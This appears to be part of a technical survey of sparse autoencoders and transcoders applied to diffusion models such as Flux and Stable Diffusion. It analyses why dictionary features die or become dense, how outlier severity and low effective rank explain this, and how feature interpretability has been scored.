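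Mazur and colleagues retrained the transcoders for two blocks without FiLM. The error in the table is the share of variance a transcoder does not explain.

| Block and stream | Active features, with FiLM | Error, with FiLM | Active features, without | Error, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, image | 138 | 0.283 | 126 | 0.306 |
| 12, image | 192 | 0.287 | 202 | 0.287 |
| 6, text | more than 138 | 0.0088 | slightly more | 0.0174 |
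| 12, text | 23 | 0.0013 | 109 | 0.0013 |

FiLM makes almost no difference in the image stream, which is consistent with the small gains in TIDE's training error. In the text stream, it halves the error at block 6 and cuts the number of active features at block 12 by almost 80%, possibly because the prompt enters the network unchanged at every timestep. Much of the variation in the text stream between steps would then come from the timestep itself, and without FiLM the dictionary would have to use features to represent it.

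Of the 32 transcoders, those for the image stream explain between 70% and 96% of the variance, with 82 to 605 active features per position. Those for the text stream explain about 99% or more, with 23 to 394 active features per position. The researchers attribute this difference to the text stream's feed-forward sublayers transforming their input less. When all 32 transcoders replace the original sublayers at once, the compressed image that Flux produces has an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the original. The image keeps its composition, but fine details change.

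Padding can also distort feature densities in the text stream. The software extends every prompt to 512 tokens, so a 40-token prompt leaves 472 positions of padding. A feature that marked padding would fire on 92% of positions, far above any cut-off for dense features. A feature that fires on 1% of the real tokens would have a density of under 0.1%. Excluding padding from the histogram would make it much easier to compare with one for the image stream.

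### Whether the rates change with depth

The table gives the published figures and average densities calculated from them. "No figure found" means only that the training and evaluation results don't contain the number, but it may be reported elsewhere.

| | Surkov and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Shabalin and colleagues | Mazur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and layers | Flux schnell, block 18 | PixArt-α, all 28 layers | Flux schnell, double- and single-stream blocks 9 and 18 | Flux schnell, blocks 0–15 |
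| Stream | image, update only | image | image, full residual stream | image and text, feed-forward output |
| Samples | 410 million vectors, one step | 80,000 photographs, many timesteps | 30 million vectors, mostly one step | 256 million vectors, four steps |
| Features | 12,288 | up to 73,728 | 64,000 in the main tests | 49,152 |
| Active per vector | 20 | about 3,700, if 5% refers to the dictionary | 64 in the main tests | image 82–605, text 23–394 |
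| Average density | 0.16% | 5% | 0.1% | image 0.17–1.2%, text 0.05–0.8% |
| Reconstruction | not reported | cosine similarity 0.972 in training, 0.964 in validation | over 60% of variance without whitening | image 70–96% of variance, text about 99% or more |
| Definition of dead | silent for 10 million vectors | stops activating during training, no window found | activates rarely, window not reported | none found |
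| Dead features | not reported | no figure found | over 99% raw, under 30% whitened | no figure found |
| Dense features | not reported | no figure found | not reported | no figure found |

These figures cannot show how dead rates change with depth, because no column has dead rates for two different layers. The only pair of dead rates compares raw with whitened activations, and they differ by about 70 percentage points. Comparing raw activations from an early layer with whitened ones from a late layer would therefore mostly measure the effect of whitening.

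The average number of active features per position in *DifFRACT* is the closest available substitute for per-layer rates. Between blocks 6 and 12, it rises from 138 to 192 in the image stream, while the error stays almost the same. In the text stream, it falls from more than 138 to 23, and the error also falls. Two blocks are too few to establish a trend in either stream, and an average doesn't show how many features are dead.

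Even this comparison is confounded, because the sparsity penalty is stricter in some blocks than in others. The typical size of the feed-forward outputs varies by a factor of 13 across blocks, streams and timesteps. Mazur and colleagues divide the reconstruction error by the variance of the outputs, which they say gives the penalty weight $\lambda$ the same meaning for all 32 transcoders, but they don't rescale the penalty. If a block's outputs double in size, its feature activations have to double too, since the decoder directions have a fixed length. The penalty then doubles while the normalised error stays the same, so it pushes features towards zero more strongly in blocks with large outputs. Dividing the outputs themselves by their standard deviation before training would remove this difference. Counting silent features over the same window at every block would then give the comparison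 by depth that the table lacks.

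## Why features die: the mean and the rank of the activations, 2026

Many dead features are dead before the first training step, according to the main finding of *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Elana Simon, Etowah Adams and James Zou presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. If they are right, rescaling Flux's activations may have kept most of the features in Shabalin and colleagues' dictionaries alive because it also subtracted the average activation.

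Simon and colleagues trained identical TopK SAEs, with 8,192 features and $k = 64$, on a middle layer from each of a range of models. The SAE trained on GPT-2 had almost no dead features, while the one trained on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, had 72%. The kind of model can't fully explain the difference, because the rate in ESM3, another protein model, falls from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. In the layers with many dead features, a few of the numbers in the activation vector were large and nearly the same on every sample.

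### The shift and the signal

Write $\mu$ for the average activation vector. If the SAE's biases start at zero, the pre-activation of feature $i$ before training has two parts:

$$p_i(x) = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}} .$$

The shift is the same for every sample, and only the signal depends on the input. When $\mu$ is long, the shift can be so large that the signal never changes whether the feature fires.

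For example, suppose an activation vector has two numbers. The first averages 10, the second averages 0, and they vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The dictionary has four features, and the TopK rule keeps one.

| Feature direction | Shift | With ReLU alone | With TopK, $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | fires on every sample | selected almost every time |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 6 | fires on every sample | almost never selected |
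| (0, 1) | 0 | fires on half of the samples | never selected |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −6 | never fires | never selected |

Only the third feature responds to the content of the input, and TopK removes it. The first feature is active on every input because it points strongly along the mean vector, and the fourth is dead because it points strongly in the opposite direction. Dense and dead features therefore tend to appear together when the mean is large.

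### Outlier severity and the two formulas

Simon and colleagues measure the problem with a ratio they call outlier severity:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations, one for each number in the activation vector. In the example above, $\gamma$ is $10/\sqrt{2}$, or about 7. The ratio depends only on the length of the average vector, so one number with an average of 1,000 has the same effect as ten numbers with averages of 316.

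The share of features that start out dead follows from $\gamma$ in a few steps:

1. Encoder directions start as random vectors of length one. In $d$ dimensions, the shifts $w_i \cdot \mu$ then follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{d}$.
2. By the same argument, a feature's signal varies across samples with a standard deviation of about $\lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{d}$.
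3. Over $N$ samples, the largest signal is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. For 100,000 samples, $C$ is about 4.26.
4. A feature with a shift below $-C \lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{d}$ therefore stays negative on all of them.

The length of the vector cancels out, which leaves

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

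Under TopK, a positive pre-activation isn't enough. At high $\gamma$, the same features have the largest pre-activations on nearly every sample, so the bar for selection is roughly fixed. It lies at the shift that only $k$ of the $n$ features exceed, which is $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations above zero. Using this bar instead of zero gives

$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

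The following table applies both formulas to a dictionary of the size Cywiński and Deja used, with $n = 20{,}480$ and $k = 32$, so $t_k$ is about 2.96. The values of $\gamma$ are illustrative, since nobody has published the ratio for their layers. The last column is the number of places, 32, divided by the number of surviving features.

| $\gamma$ | Always negative | Never selected | Features left | Their average density |
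|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 94% | about 1,280 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 98% | about 360 | 9% |
| 10 | 33% | 99.4% | about 120 | 27% |
| 20 | 42% | 99.7% | about 60 | 51% |
| no limit | 50% | 99.8% | 32 | 100% |

The "never selected" column includes the features that are always negative. At $\gamma = 5$, the surviving features fire 56 times as often as the average feature in a healthy dictionary of this size. In a plain ReLU dictionary at this $\gamma$, another 20% of features would fire on every sample because the bell curve is symmetric, leaving only about 60% that respond to the input at all.

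The TopK formula is accurate only when $\gamma$ is above about 3, because at lower values the signal can reorder the features and the threshold is no longer fixed. Both formulas also assume independent samples, but vectors from the same image are not independent. The effect is small. If 100,000 vectors were equivalent to only 10,000 independent ones, the figures at $\gamma = 5$ would be 23% and 98.7%.

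### How well γ predicts dead features in real models

In synthetic data, where Simon and colleagues could set $\gamma$ directly, dead features increased steadily with it. This held whether they changed the mean or the spread, and for dictionaries 10 to 100 times the length of the vector.

They then counted dead features at initialisation for 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the dead rate was 0.82 for features that were always negative and 0.89 for features that lost the TopK competition. A correlation of 1 would mean that $\gamma$ ranks all the layers exactly by dead rate. This is impressive for a formula with no fitted parameters, although neighbouring layers of the same model are far from independent tests.

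The researchers normalised each activation vector before measuring $\gamma$. Making a vector ten times as long makes all its pre-activations ten times as large but keeps their order, so TopK selects the same features. Long vectors still inflate $\lVert \sigma \rVert$, which makes $\gamma$ look too small. Without the normalisation, the correlation across the layers of DINOv3-7B, an image-recognition model, had the wrong sign (−0.61).

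Some layers have fewer dead features than the ReLU formula predicts, because real signals can have heavier tails than a bell curve. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal in 100,000 samples is typically 8 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a bell curve, which is enough to activate some features that the formula counts as dead. In the affected layers of ESM3 and a related model, the actual rate of dead features is 5 to 15% below the prediction.

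### Two routes to recovery

A feature that is dead at the start can revive during training. In synthetic data, Simon and colleagues found that always-negative features recover much more slowly than features that only lose the competition.

The features that initially win selection fire on every sample, so they quickly learn to reconstruct the average vector. Their activations grow until they have captured this average and then shrink, which lowers the activation other features need to be selected. At $\gamma = 20$, most features that had been losing the competition for selection revived this way within about 200,000 training steps, even when the researchers froze the SAE's bias.

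An always-negative feature can revive only if the bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ moves towards the mean $\mu$. When the bias was frozen, none of these features revived. When $\gamma$ was 5 or less, the bias learned about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had learned about 90% at $\gamma = 20$, but only 50 to 70% when $\gamma$ was 30 or more, where 75 to 90% of the features were still dead.

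The bias approaches the mean slowly for two reasons. First, an encoder weight multiplies the input, so a small change in the weight has a large effect when the input is large, whereas a change in the bias has the same effect whatever the input. Second, the features reconstruct the mean before the bias does, which leaves little error to move the bias towards it. With the features frozen, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, compared with only 87% after a million steps of normal training.

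Until the bias matches the mean, some features have to supply the rest of it on every sample. Dense features could therefore persist as long as the always-negative ones stay dead, although the paper doesn't measure how density changes during training.

Recovery also depends on the absolute length of the mean, which $\gamma$ doesn't capture. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and start with about 98% dead features. But the average vector is about 80,000 units long in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, AlphaFold3 still had 98% dead features, while ESM3 had 83%. (The 72% for AlphaFold3 comes from a different comparison, so it isn't the worst case.)

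### Why AuxK helps only at moderate γ

AuxK gives always-negative features no gradient, and it doesn't noticeably speed up the bias either.

When the winning features shrink and the TopK threshold falls, some features drop below zero and become always negative, which Simon and colleagues call collateral death. This offsets 29% of the recovery from TopK competition at $\gamma = 14$, 50% at $\gamma = 20$, and roughly all of it at 30 or more. AuxK keeps features that are losing the competition from falling below zero, and it prevents nearly all collateral death up to a $\gamma$ of about 20. At 30, it hardly helps, because the drop is too steep and most of the always-negative features were dead from the start.

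In the detailed measurements at $\gamma = 20$, features that lose the competition recover at about the same speed with or without AuxK, although the paper's introduction says that AuxK speeds up their recovery.

AuxK can sometimes revive dead features even at high $\gamma$. In one synthetic run at $\gamma = 40$, it brought the dead rate close to zero after about 800,000 steps. But in a larger dictionary with 8,192 features, over 84% stayed dead at every learning rate except the highest. On layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, AuxK reduced dead features from 75% to about 25% and then stopped improving.

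Ghost gradients also fail when the activations have a large mean, probably because the exponential they use is tiny for very negative pre-activations. At a pre-activation of −10, its slope is about 0.00005.

### Starting the bias at the mean

Because the bias takes so long to learn the mean, initializing it to the mean is the obvious fix. With $b_{\text{pre}} = \mu$, the shift disappears and the pre-activation is $w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$. This is equivalent to subtracting the mean from every sample, and it adds no computation during training.

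Mean-centring the activations reduced the share of features dead at initialisation from 83% to near zero in ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3, without an auxiliary loss. It made little difference for GPT-2, whose $\gamma$ is below 1. On layer 24 of ESM3, the dead rate stayed near zero throughout training.

The surviving features were also better. A centred ESM3 dictionary with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred one with 8,192. In synthetic data, the learned directions matched the true ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, up from 0.38. These results matter more than the lower dead rates, because reviving features could just add useless ones.

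In four of the 19 models, a few samples with extremely long vectors pull the ordinary mean away from the other samples. Subtracting that mean from the activations of one layer of DINOv3-B raised the dead rate from 57.6% to 91.7%, while subtracting the geometric median lowered it to zero. SAEs that initialize their bias at the geometric median, as in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, should therefore avoid this problem.

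*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) independently checks this using the same ratio. Norton trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, where the ratio is 0.904, and raised it artificially. At four and eight times the original value, most features that were dead at the end had been alive at the start, and most of these died within the first 50 steps. A large mean can therefore kill features during training as well as before it. Norton's explanation is that one training step can change all of a feature's weights in the same direction, which moves its pre-activation a long way on every sample at once. His evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the effect of the mean. In another test, with a learning rate of 0.003, subtracting the average reduced dead features from 40.7% to 0.5%.

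Centring can't prevent deaths unrelated to the mean. With a strong enough L1 penalty, about 80% of the features in a centred ReLU dictionary died during training, though none were dead at the start.

### When the activations vary in too few directions

Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, was the only model where centring the middle layer left many dead features. Centring lowered the share of features dead at initialisation from 96% to 73%, and 58% were still dead after training. According to the plain-language summary in the ICML listing of *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, centring eliminated death in every model tested, but this is not true of Evo1.

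In Evo1, 4 of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance. After centring, a feature's pre-activation has variance $w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_i$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Features that point along the few large components have large pre-activations, so TopK keeps selecting them. Most other features are never selected, even though, with centring, no feature's pre-activation is always negative.

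The usual measure of this imbalance is the effective rank. It treats each component's share of the variance as a probability $q_j$ and takes the exponential of the entropy:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j q_j \ln q_j\Big).$$

Four components with equal variance have an effective rank of 4. If one of them has 97% of the variance and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

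PCA whitening, the rotation and rescaling that Shabalin and colleagues used on Flux, removes the imbalance. It brought the dead rate at initialisation to zero in every model, including Evo1. Simon and colleagues also tried partial whitening, which raises each component's variance to the power $1 - \alpha$. In Evo1, dead features disappeared at an $\alpha$ of about 0.6, which turns a thousandfold difference in variance into a sixteenfold one. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation without rotating first reduced the dead rate only from 73% to 49%, because it doesn't remove the correlations between coordinates.

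Because whitening gives every direction equal weight, it could fill the dictionary with features for unimportant details. In language models, at least, it seems to improve feature quality. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Saraswatula and Klindt, 2025) found that whitening raised the accuracy of classifiers using only the best feature from 0.754 to 0.809 for TopK SAEs, with small losses in explained variance.

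Active subspace initialisation leaves the data alone and changes the SAE's starting weights instead. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, developed it for the outputs of attention layers in language models, which vary in fewer directions than the residual stream. If the columns of $V$ are the main directions of variation, the method projects each random decoder direction $w$ onto them,

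$$w \leftarrow V V^\top w,$$

and starts the encoder with the same directions. No feature then begins in a part of the space where almost nothing happens.

In dictionaries with a million features, the projection and a modified optimiser, SparseAdam, together reduced dead features from 87% to below 1%. SparseAdam skips features with no gradient, so their running averages don't become outdated. Both were necessary at this size. The projection alone left more dead features than AuxK but still gave better reconstruction, which suggests that many of the features AuxK revives contribute little to reconstruction. Wang and colleagues found a close correlation between low rank and dead features but left open whether one causes the other. Simon and colleagues' partial-whitening experiment is stronger evidence of causation, at least for Evo1.

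The projection doesn't solve the most extreme cases. In Evo1, it helped only when it kept one or two directions, which confines the whole dictionary to a line or a plane at the start of training.

Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the vector's length. Their table doesn't support such a clean cut-off. Of the eight models listed below 2%, five had at least 20% dead features after centring, but the other three, including an image diffusion model, had 2.3% or less.

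### Stable Diffusion 3.5

The 454 combinations include 37 layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a diffusion transformer. AlphaFold3 also contains a diffusion module, but the activations in this study came from its Pairformer, an earlier part of the network. The dead rates for AlphaFold3 are therefore not evidence about diffusion.

In layer 4 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, 61.4% of the features were dead at initialisation, and centring reduced this to zero. For each model, the table lists the layer with the most dead features after centring, so none of the other 36 layers had more. This comparison across depth is more complete than in any of the Flux or PixArt-α papers, but it covers only untrained dictionaries.

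Without centring, training did not solve the problem. In layer 37, the share of features that lost the competition fell by 79 percentage points, but the share that were always negative rose by 76. After 100,000 steps, the bias had learned less than 0.3% of the mean. Centring also worked for JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold, and reduced dead features from 67.7% to zero.

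These activations came from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten categories, and the paper doesn't report which timesteps it used. The results may not hold for a dictionary trained on a full range of generated images at many noise levels.

Training one dictionary on Flux activations with only the mean removed would show whether centring alone could have revived the dead features in Shabalin and colleagues' experiments.

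There seems to be no published $\gamma$ for Flux or any diffusion U-Net, and Simon and colleagues give dead rates for Stable Diffusion 3.5 but not its $\gamma$. Research on "massive activations", the few very large numbers in a transformer's activation vectors, gives some indirect evidence. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) reports that the largest dimension varies much less across image patches, relative to its mean, than the tenth or twentieth largest. In Flux, the massive activations are always in dimensions 154 and 1446. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) similarly finds that a small set of dimensions accounts for most of the average activation in diffusion transformers. A large, steady value in a fixed dimension raises $\gamma$, but these papers don't calculate $\gamma$ over a dictionary's whole training set.

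*Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) finds the pattern in every layer of Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, and *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds it in every layer of DiT-XL. These results don't show what $\gamma$ would be in a U-Net.

### A prediction for pooled timesteps

*Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* shows that massive activations in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux also grow steadily as the noise decreases. Subtracting one overall mean from a pooled dictionary's samples does not remove these differences between noise levels. The following prediction comes from the theory, and nobody seems to have tested it.

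Suppose the average vector points in the same direction in both halves of denoising, but is 5 times as long as the spread $\lVert \sigma \rVert$ in the first half and 15 times as long in the second. The overall mean is then 10 times the spread within each half. Pooling the halves adds the difference between their means to the total spread, so the pooled $\gamma$ is only $10/\sqrt{1 + 5^2}$, or about 2, although it is 5 and 15 in the separate halves.

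Centring on the overall mean brings the pooled $\gamma$ to zero but leaves an offset of 5 in each half, with opposite signs. With $k = 32$ and 20,480 features, about 98.2% of features would never be selected in any given half. Different features would survive in each half because the offsets have opposite signs, so about 96% of the dictionary would still be dead at initialisation.

Almost all of these features would be inactive because TopK selects others with larger activations, and they can recover from this without the bias. The theory therefore predicts many dead features at the start of training, far fewer at the end, and some features that mainly indicate the timestep. One of Cywiński and Deja's pooled dictionaries had no dead features after training, which is compatible with this prediction, but they published no count from the start of training.

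Real offsets change gradually, so the initial dead rate should be lower than in this two-part example. Features for image content should survive most easily at timesteps whose mean is close to the overall mean, and lose to timestep features at the start and end of denoising. The same applies to grid positions if their means differ enough.

Researchers could check this without training an SAE by applying a random encoder to stored activations, subtracting the overall mean, and counting the features that are never selected. They could then subtract each timestep's mean and count again. If the prediction is right, the second count should be much lower.

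## How many live features can be interpreted, and how much of the model they cover

*Revelio* counted uninterpretable features, but only among 100 of the most strongly activating ones in each layer. No one seems to have published the share of uninterpretable features in a complete diffusion dictionary. Most available tests report averages, which are consistent with a wide range of shares.

### Similarity among the images that activate a feature

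Surkov and colleagues measured specificity, their term for how much the images that activate a feature have in common. For each feature, they ranked these images by average activation, drew ten at random from the top 5%, and averaged the CLIP similarity across all pairs. They ran the same test on neurons, the individual numbers inside the blocks' feed-forward layers. The table gives the average for each block, with the standard deviation across features or neurons in brackets.

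| Block | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 (0.10) | 0.65 (0.09) |
| mid.0 | 0.70 (0.10) | 0.67 (0.07) |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 (0.10) | 0.67 (0.07) |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 (0.09) | 0.66 (0.08) |

Random images score 0.57 and images made from the same prompt score 0.89. The SAE features score higher than the neurons in every block, but by only 0.03 in mid.0. In down.2.1, principal components averaged 0.58 overall, barely above the score for random images, and the first 50 averaged 0.66.

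These scores cover only strong activations. A feature might fire strongly on sneakers and weakly on a mixture of unrelated things, and the test would leave out 95% of the images that activate it.

CLIP similarity also depends mostly on what images are about, so it can underrate features for colour or texture. A feature for a particular shade of orange might fire on sunsets and fruit juice, which have low CLIP similarity. This matters most for up.0.1, which adds much of the colour and texture. For each feature, the researchers measured how far the colours in the active regions were from their average, on a scale from 0 to 765. The mean distance was lowest in up.0.1, at 73.8, compared with 84.7 to 86.3 in the other blocks and 90.7 for random images. Some up.0.1 features with low specificity may therefore have a clear meaning.

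### Why an average gives no share

The following three invented dictionaries all have the same average and standard deviation as mid.0:

| Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Share below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of features at 0.75, 20% at 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 50% at 0.80, 50% at 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 20% at 0.90, 80% at 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 80% |

To find the share of uninterpretable features, researchers have to set a threshold score and count the features below it. One reasonable choice is the score that only 5% of random sets of ten images would exceed. In the published baseline, random images have a mean score of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.09, so if the scores are normally distributed, the threshold is $0.57 + 1.645 \times 0.09$, or about 0.72.

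But the paper doesn't specify whether each baseline score compares two images or averages over ten. If it compares two, the 0.72 threshold is too strict, because averages over ten images vary less. With a standard deviation of 0.03, for example, the threshold would be 0.62. If the feature scores follow a bell curve, 58% of mid.0 features fall below 0.72 but only 21% below 0.62. For down.2.1, the shares are 34% and 8%. Surkov and colleagues must have the individual scores, so they could replace these estimates with a count.

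*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* is unusual in scoring nearly a whole dictionary, although it studies a language model. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature from 50 samples. It then used the description to predict whether the feature would fire on up to 200 other samples, about half of which did activate it. The score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of predicted firings that were right) and recall $R$ (the share of actual firings that were predicted):

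$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Of the 16,384 features, 288 (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, which the paper treats as the level of random guessing. The share of failures is therefore 46% with a threshold of 0.5 and about 98% with a threshold of 0.75.

An F1 threshold of 0.5 is too lenient, because a description so vague that GPT-4o predicts a firing every time has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Recall was consistently higher than precision in this study, so many descriptions were probably too general.

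Some of the failures may also come from the test. GPT-4o received the text around each sample but not the X-rays, so it could have missed features for things visible only in the image. The researchers also accidentally reversed the order of the feature groups during training, which seems to have made the features slightly less interpretable. The 46% is therefore a poor guide to the figure for an image model.

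### Captions and sensitivity

Surkov and colleagues also had GPT-4o write captions for the features of down.2.1. For each feature, GPT-4o saw images that didn't activate it, images with steadily increasing activation, and the images that activated it most strongly. It also saw a second copy of each activating image, with white masks over the inactive regions. Typical captions were "Yarn and Knitting Textiles" and "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses", but one was "Concept of containment or organized enclosure". The instructions didn't let GPT-4o answer that there was no pattern, so a caption doesn't show that a feature is interpretable.

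The researchers found the captions for the other three blocks unsatisfactory and link this to those features' subtler effects on the image. Three of the four dictionaries therefore have no caption results.

The captions for down.2.1 features had a CLIP similarity of 0.21 to images that strongly activate the feature, 0.12 to random images, and 0.25 to images generated from the caption itself. The captions therefore score about 70% of the way from the random level to the practical maximum of 0.25. Images generated from an empty prompt with only one feature activated had a similarity of 0.19 to that feature's caption, so many of these features can create roughly what their captions describe.

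The next test, sensitivity, asks how often a feature fires when it should. The researchers took the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each caption, generated an image from each, and checked where the feature was active. On average:

- The feature fired somewhere in 60% of the images.
- It covered more than 10% of the area in 40%.
- It covered more than 30% of the area in 27%.

The area limits are harsh for small objects, since a pair of glasses seldom fills a third of a picture. The 60% figure is a fairer measure, but it has a standard deviation of 32 percentage points across features, so some respond almost every time and others rarely. A feature can also miss an image without being faulty, because the caption may be wrong or SDXL Turbo may have left the object out.

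A feature can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, a feature captioned "sneakers" that fires only on red sneakers would have high specificity but miss most of the images that match its caption.

### Scores for 70 chosen concepts

Cywiński and Deja started from a list of concepts, 20 objects and 50 styles, and looked for the features that belong to each. If $\mu_i(c)$ is the average activation of feature $i$ on images with concept $c$ at a given timestep, and $\mu_i(\neg c)$ is its average on images without it, the score is

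$$\text{score}_i(c) = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)} .$$

Each fraction is the feature's share of total activation. A feature that carries 2% of the activation on cat images and 0.1% on the rest scores 0.019 for cats (0.02 − 0.001).

Most features scored close to zero, and the researchers conclude that the SAE learns only a few concept-specific features. Their method uses an average of 1.9 features to remove an object from generated images.

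That average follows from the percentile settings. The method selects the features whose scores are above a percentile tuned separately for each object. With 20,480 features and the usual way of calculating percentiles, the 99.999th percentile selects one feature, the 99.995th selects two, and the 99.99th selects three. Eight objects use the first setting, six the second and six the third, which gives an average of exactly 1.9. The average therefore shows how many features worked well for removal, and many more features could respond to cats without being among the top three.

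For each style, the method always selects one feature per timestep. At any one timestep, it selects at most 50 of the 20,480 features in the style dictionary and 38 of the 20,480 in the object dictionary, or about 0.2% of each. GPT-4o's descriptions of some selected features fit their objects well, but these features were among the most likely to have a clear meaning.

A low score on all 70 concepts doesn't show that a feature is meaningless, for several reasons:

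- **The concept may not be on the list.** One of the 20 prompts for scoring styles describes a dog in aviator goggles. The same prompts appear in every style, so a feature for goggles would score about zero for all 50 of them.
- **Many concepts may share the feature.** A feature for shadows would have a similar share of the activation with and without any particular object.
- **The feature may be small.** If a feature for whiskers fires only on cats but carries just 0.01% of the activation there, its score is 0.0001.

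The paper provides some evidence that low-scoring features carry information. In a classification test, the researchers guessed the object in an image from the labels of the five images with the most similar feature activations. This worked well at most timesteps with only the selected features. It also did much better than chance with the same number of randomly chosen features, nearly all of which must have had low scores. These features may have responded only to things that tend to accompany an object, such as water around a jellyfish, but they would still have a meaning.

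### Automated descriptions on Flux

For Flux, Shabalin and colleagues built a pipeline that writes and scores feature descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash receives the images that activate a feature most strongly, with the active regions painted blue, and describes what they share. A second call to the same model takes one image at a time and rates how well the description fits it, from 0 to 1. The researchers instruct the model to be very critical in this step and to give vague descriptions a low rating.

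The team compared SAE features with ITDA entries, which are stored activation vectors, and with neurons from the feed-forward layers. SAE features and ITDA entries were about equally interpretable, and neurons were generally less so, although a few scored very high. The paper shows the scores only as histograms, without averages or a threshold. The scores exclude dead features, which made up as much as 30% of the SAE features, so a share calculated from the histograms would be a share of the live features.

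Manual inspection showed that ITDA entries usually stood for general attributes such as colours, textures or image regions, while SAE features more often stood for objects such as hats and faces. The scores did not reflect this difference. "Reddish areas" and "hats" can both be accurate descriptions, but a feature for hats is far more useful to someone editing a picture. The researchers also warn that the pipeline may favour simple traits such as colour.

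The description of the method mentions only images that activate the feature. If the test used no other images, it didn't check whether the feature fires on everything that fits its label. A feature labeled "hat" could then receive a perfect score even if it responds to only one hat in ten.

### Whether dense features are noise

Dense features do worst on most of these tests, and there is some disagreement about whether training should penalise them. The simplest argument for a penalty is that they take up places under TopK but carry little information about any one sample. In the radiology study, the densest feature fired on 99.3% of samples and had an F1 of 0.40. The next densest fired on 86.8% and had an F1 of 0.67, the same as a description that fits every sample would get.

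Sun and Stolfo (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense features are meaningful. They found that dense features in language models tend to come in pairs with opposite directions. Activations can't be negative, so a feature can add its direction but never subtract it. A quantity that varies around zero therefore needs one feature for its positive values and another for its negative values. One of the two fires on almost every sample, and each may have a density of around 50%.

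They then removed the directions covered by the dense features and trained new SAEs on what was left, and few dense features appeared. If training produced dense features regardless of the data, new ones should have formed in other directions. Their cause must therefore lie in the activations.

This doesn't prove that the language model uses the dense features. A large average activation, which is the same on every sample, would also create dense features that disappear when its direction is removed. Sun and Stolfo's classification of dense features by function is a stronger argument. Some track position in the text, others parts of speech, and others help regulate how certain the model is about the next word.

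Position is the function that applies most easily to images, and diffusion models could also have dense features for the timestep. If one feature were active during the first half of denoising and another during the second, both would be dense and have a clear meaning.

Features for the timestep or for a fixed part of the grid would fail the specificity test, which uses CLIP to compare a feature's images. A timestep feature fires on every kind of picture, so ten of its images would be about as similar as ten random ones. The same applies to position features, such as the up.0.0 feature that Surkov and colleagues describe as "right part of the image". A heatmap makes the meaning of a position feature obvious, but the heatmap isn't part of CLIP's input.

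A better test for dense features would measure how much of their variation comes from timestep and position. If $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $t$ the timestep and $s$ the position, that share is

$$\rho_i = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[z_i \mid t, s]\big)}{\text{Var}(z_i)} .$$

The numerator of $\rho$ is the variance of the feature's average activation across timesteps and positions. A feature that always fires with strength 2 in the second half of denoising and never in the first has $\rho = 1$. If a feature for sky fires with strength 1 on half of the samples from the upper half of the grid and never in the lower half, $\rho$ is 1/3, and image content accounts for the other two thirds of its variation. Dense features with a low $\rho$ and no convincing caption would be the most likely to be noise.

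Density didn't correlate with F1 in the radiology study, so density alone is a poor guide to how interpretable a feature is. Among 50 features with very good descriptions, those that fired more often were somewhat better at changing the model's output as intended, with a rank correlation of 0.40. But many of these features fire on under 1% of samples, so this is weak evidence about features that fire on half of all samples.

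It therefore seems better to remove the average activation first and then test any dense features that remain. Removing the average also improved feature quality in Simon and colleagues' protein models. Penalising all dense features could make the SAE spread timestep and position over many sparser features, which would be harder to recognise.

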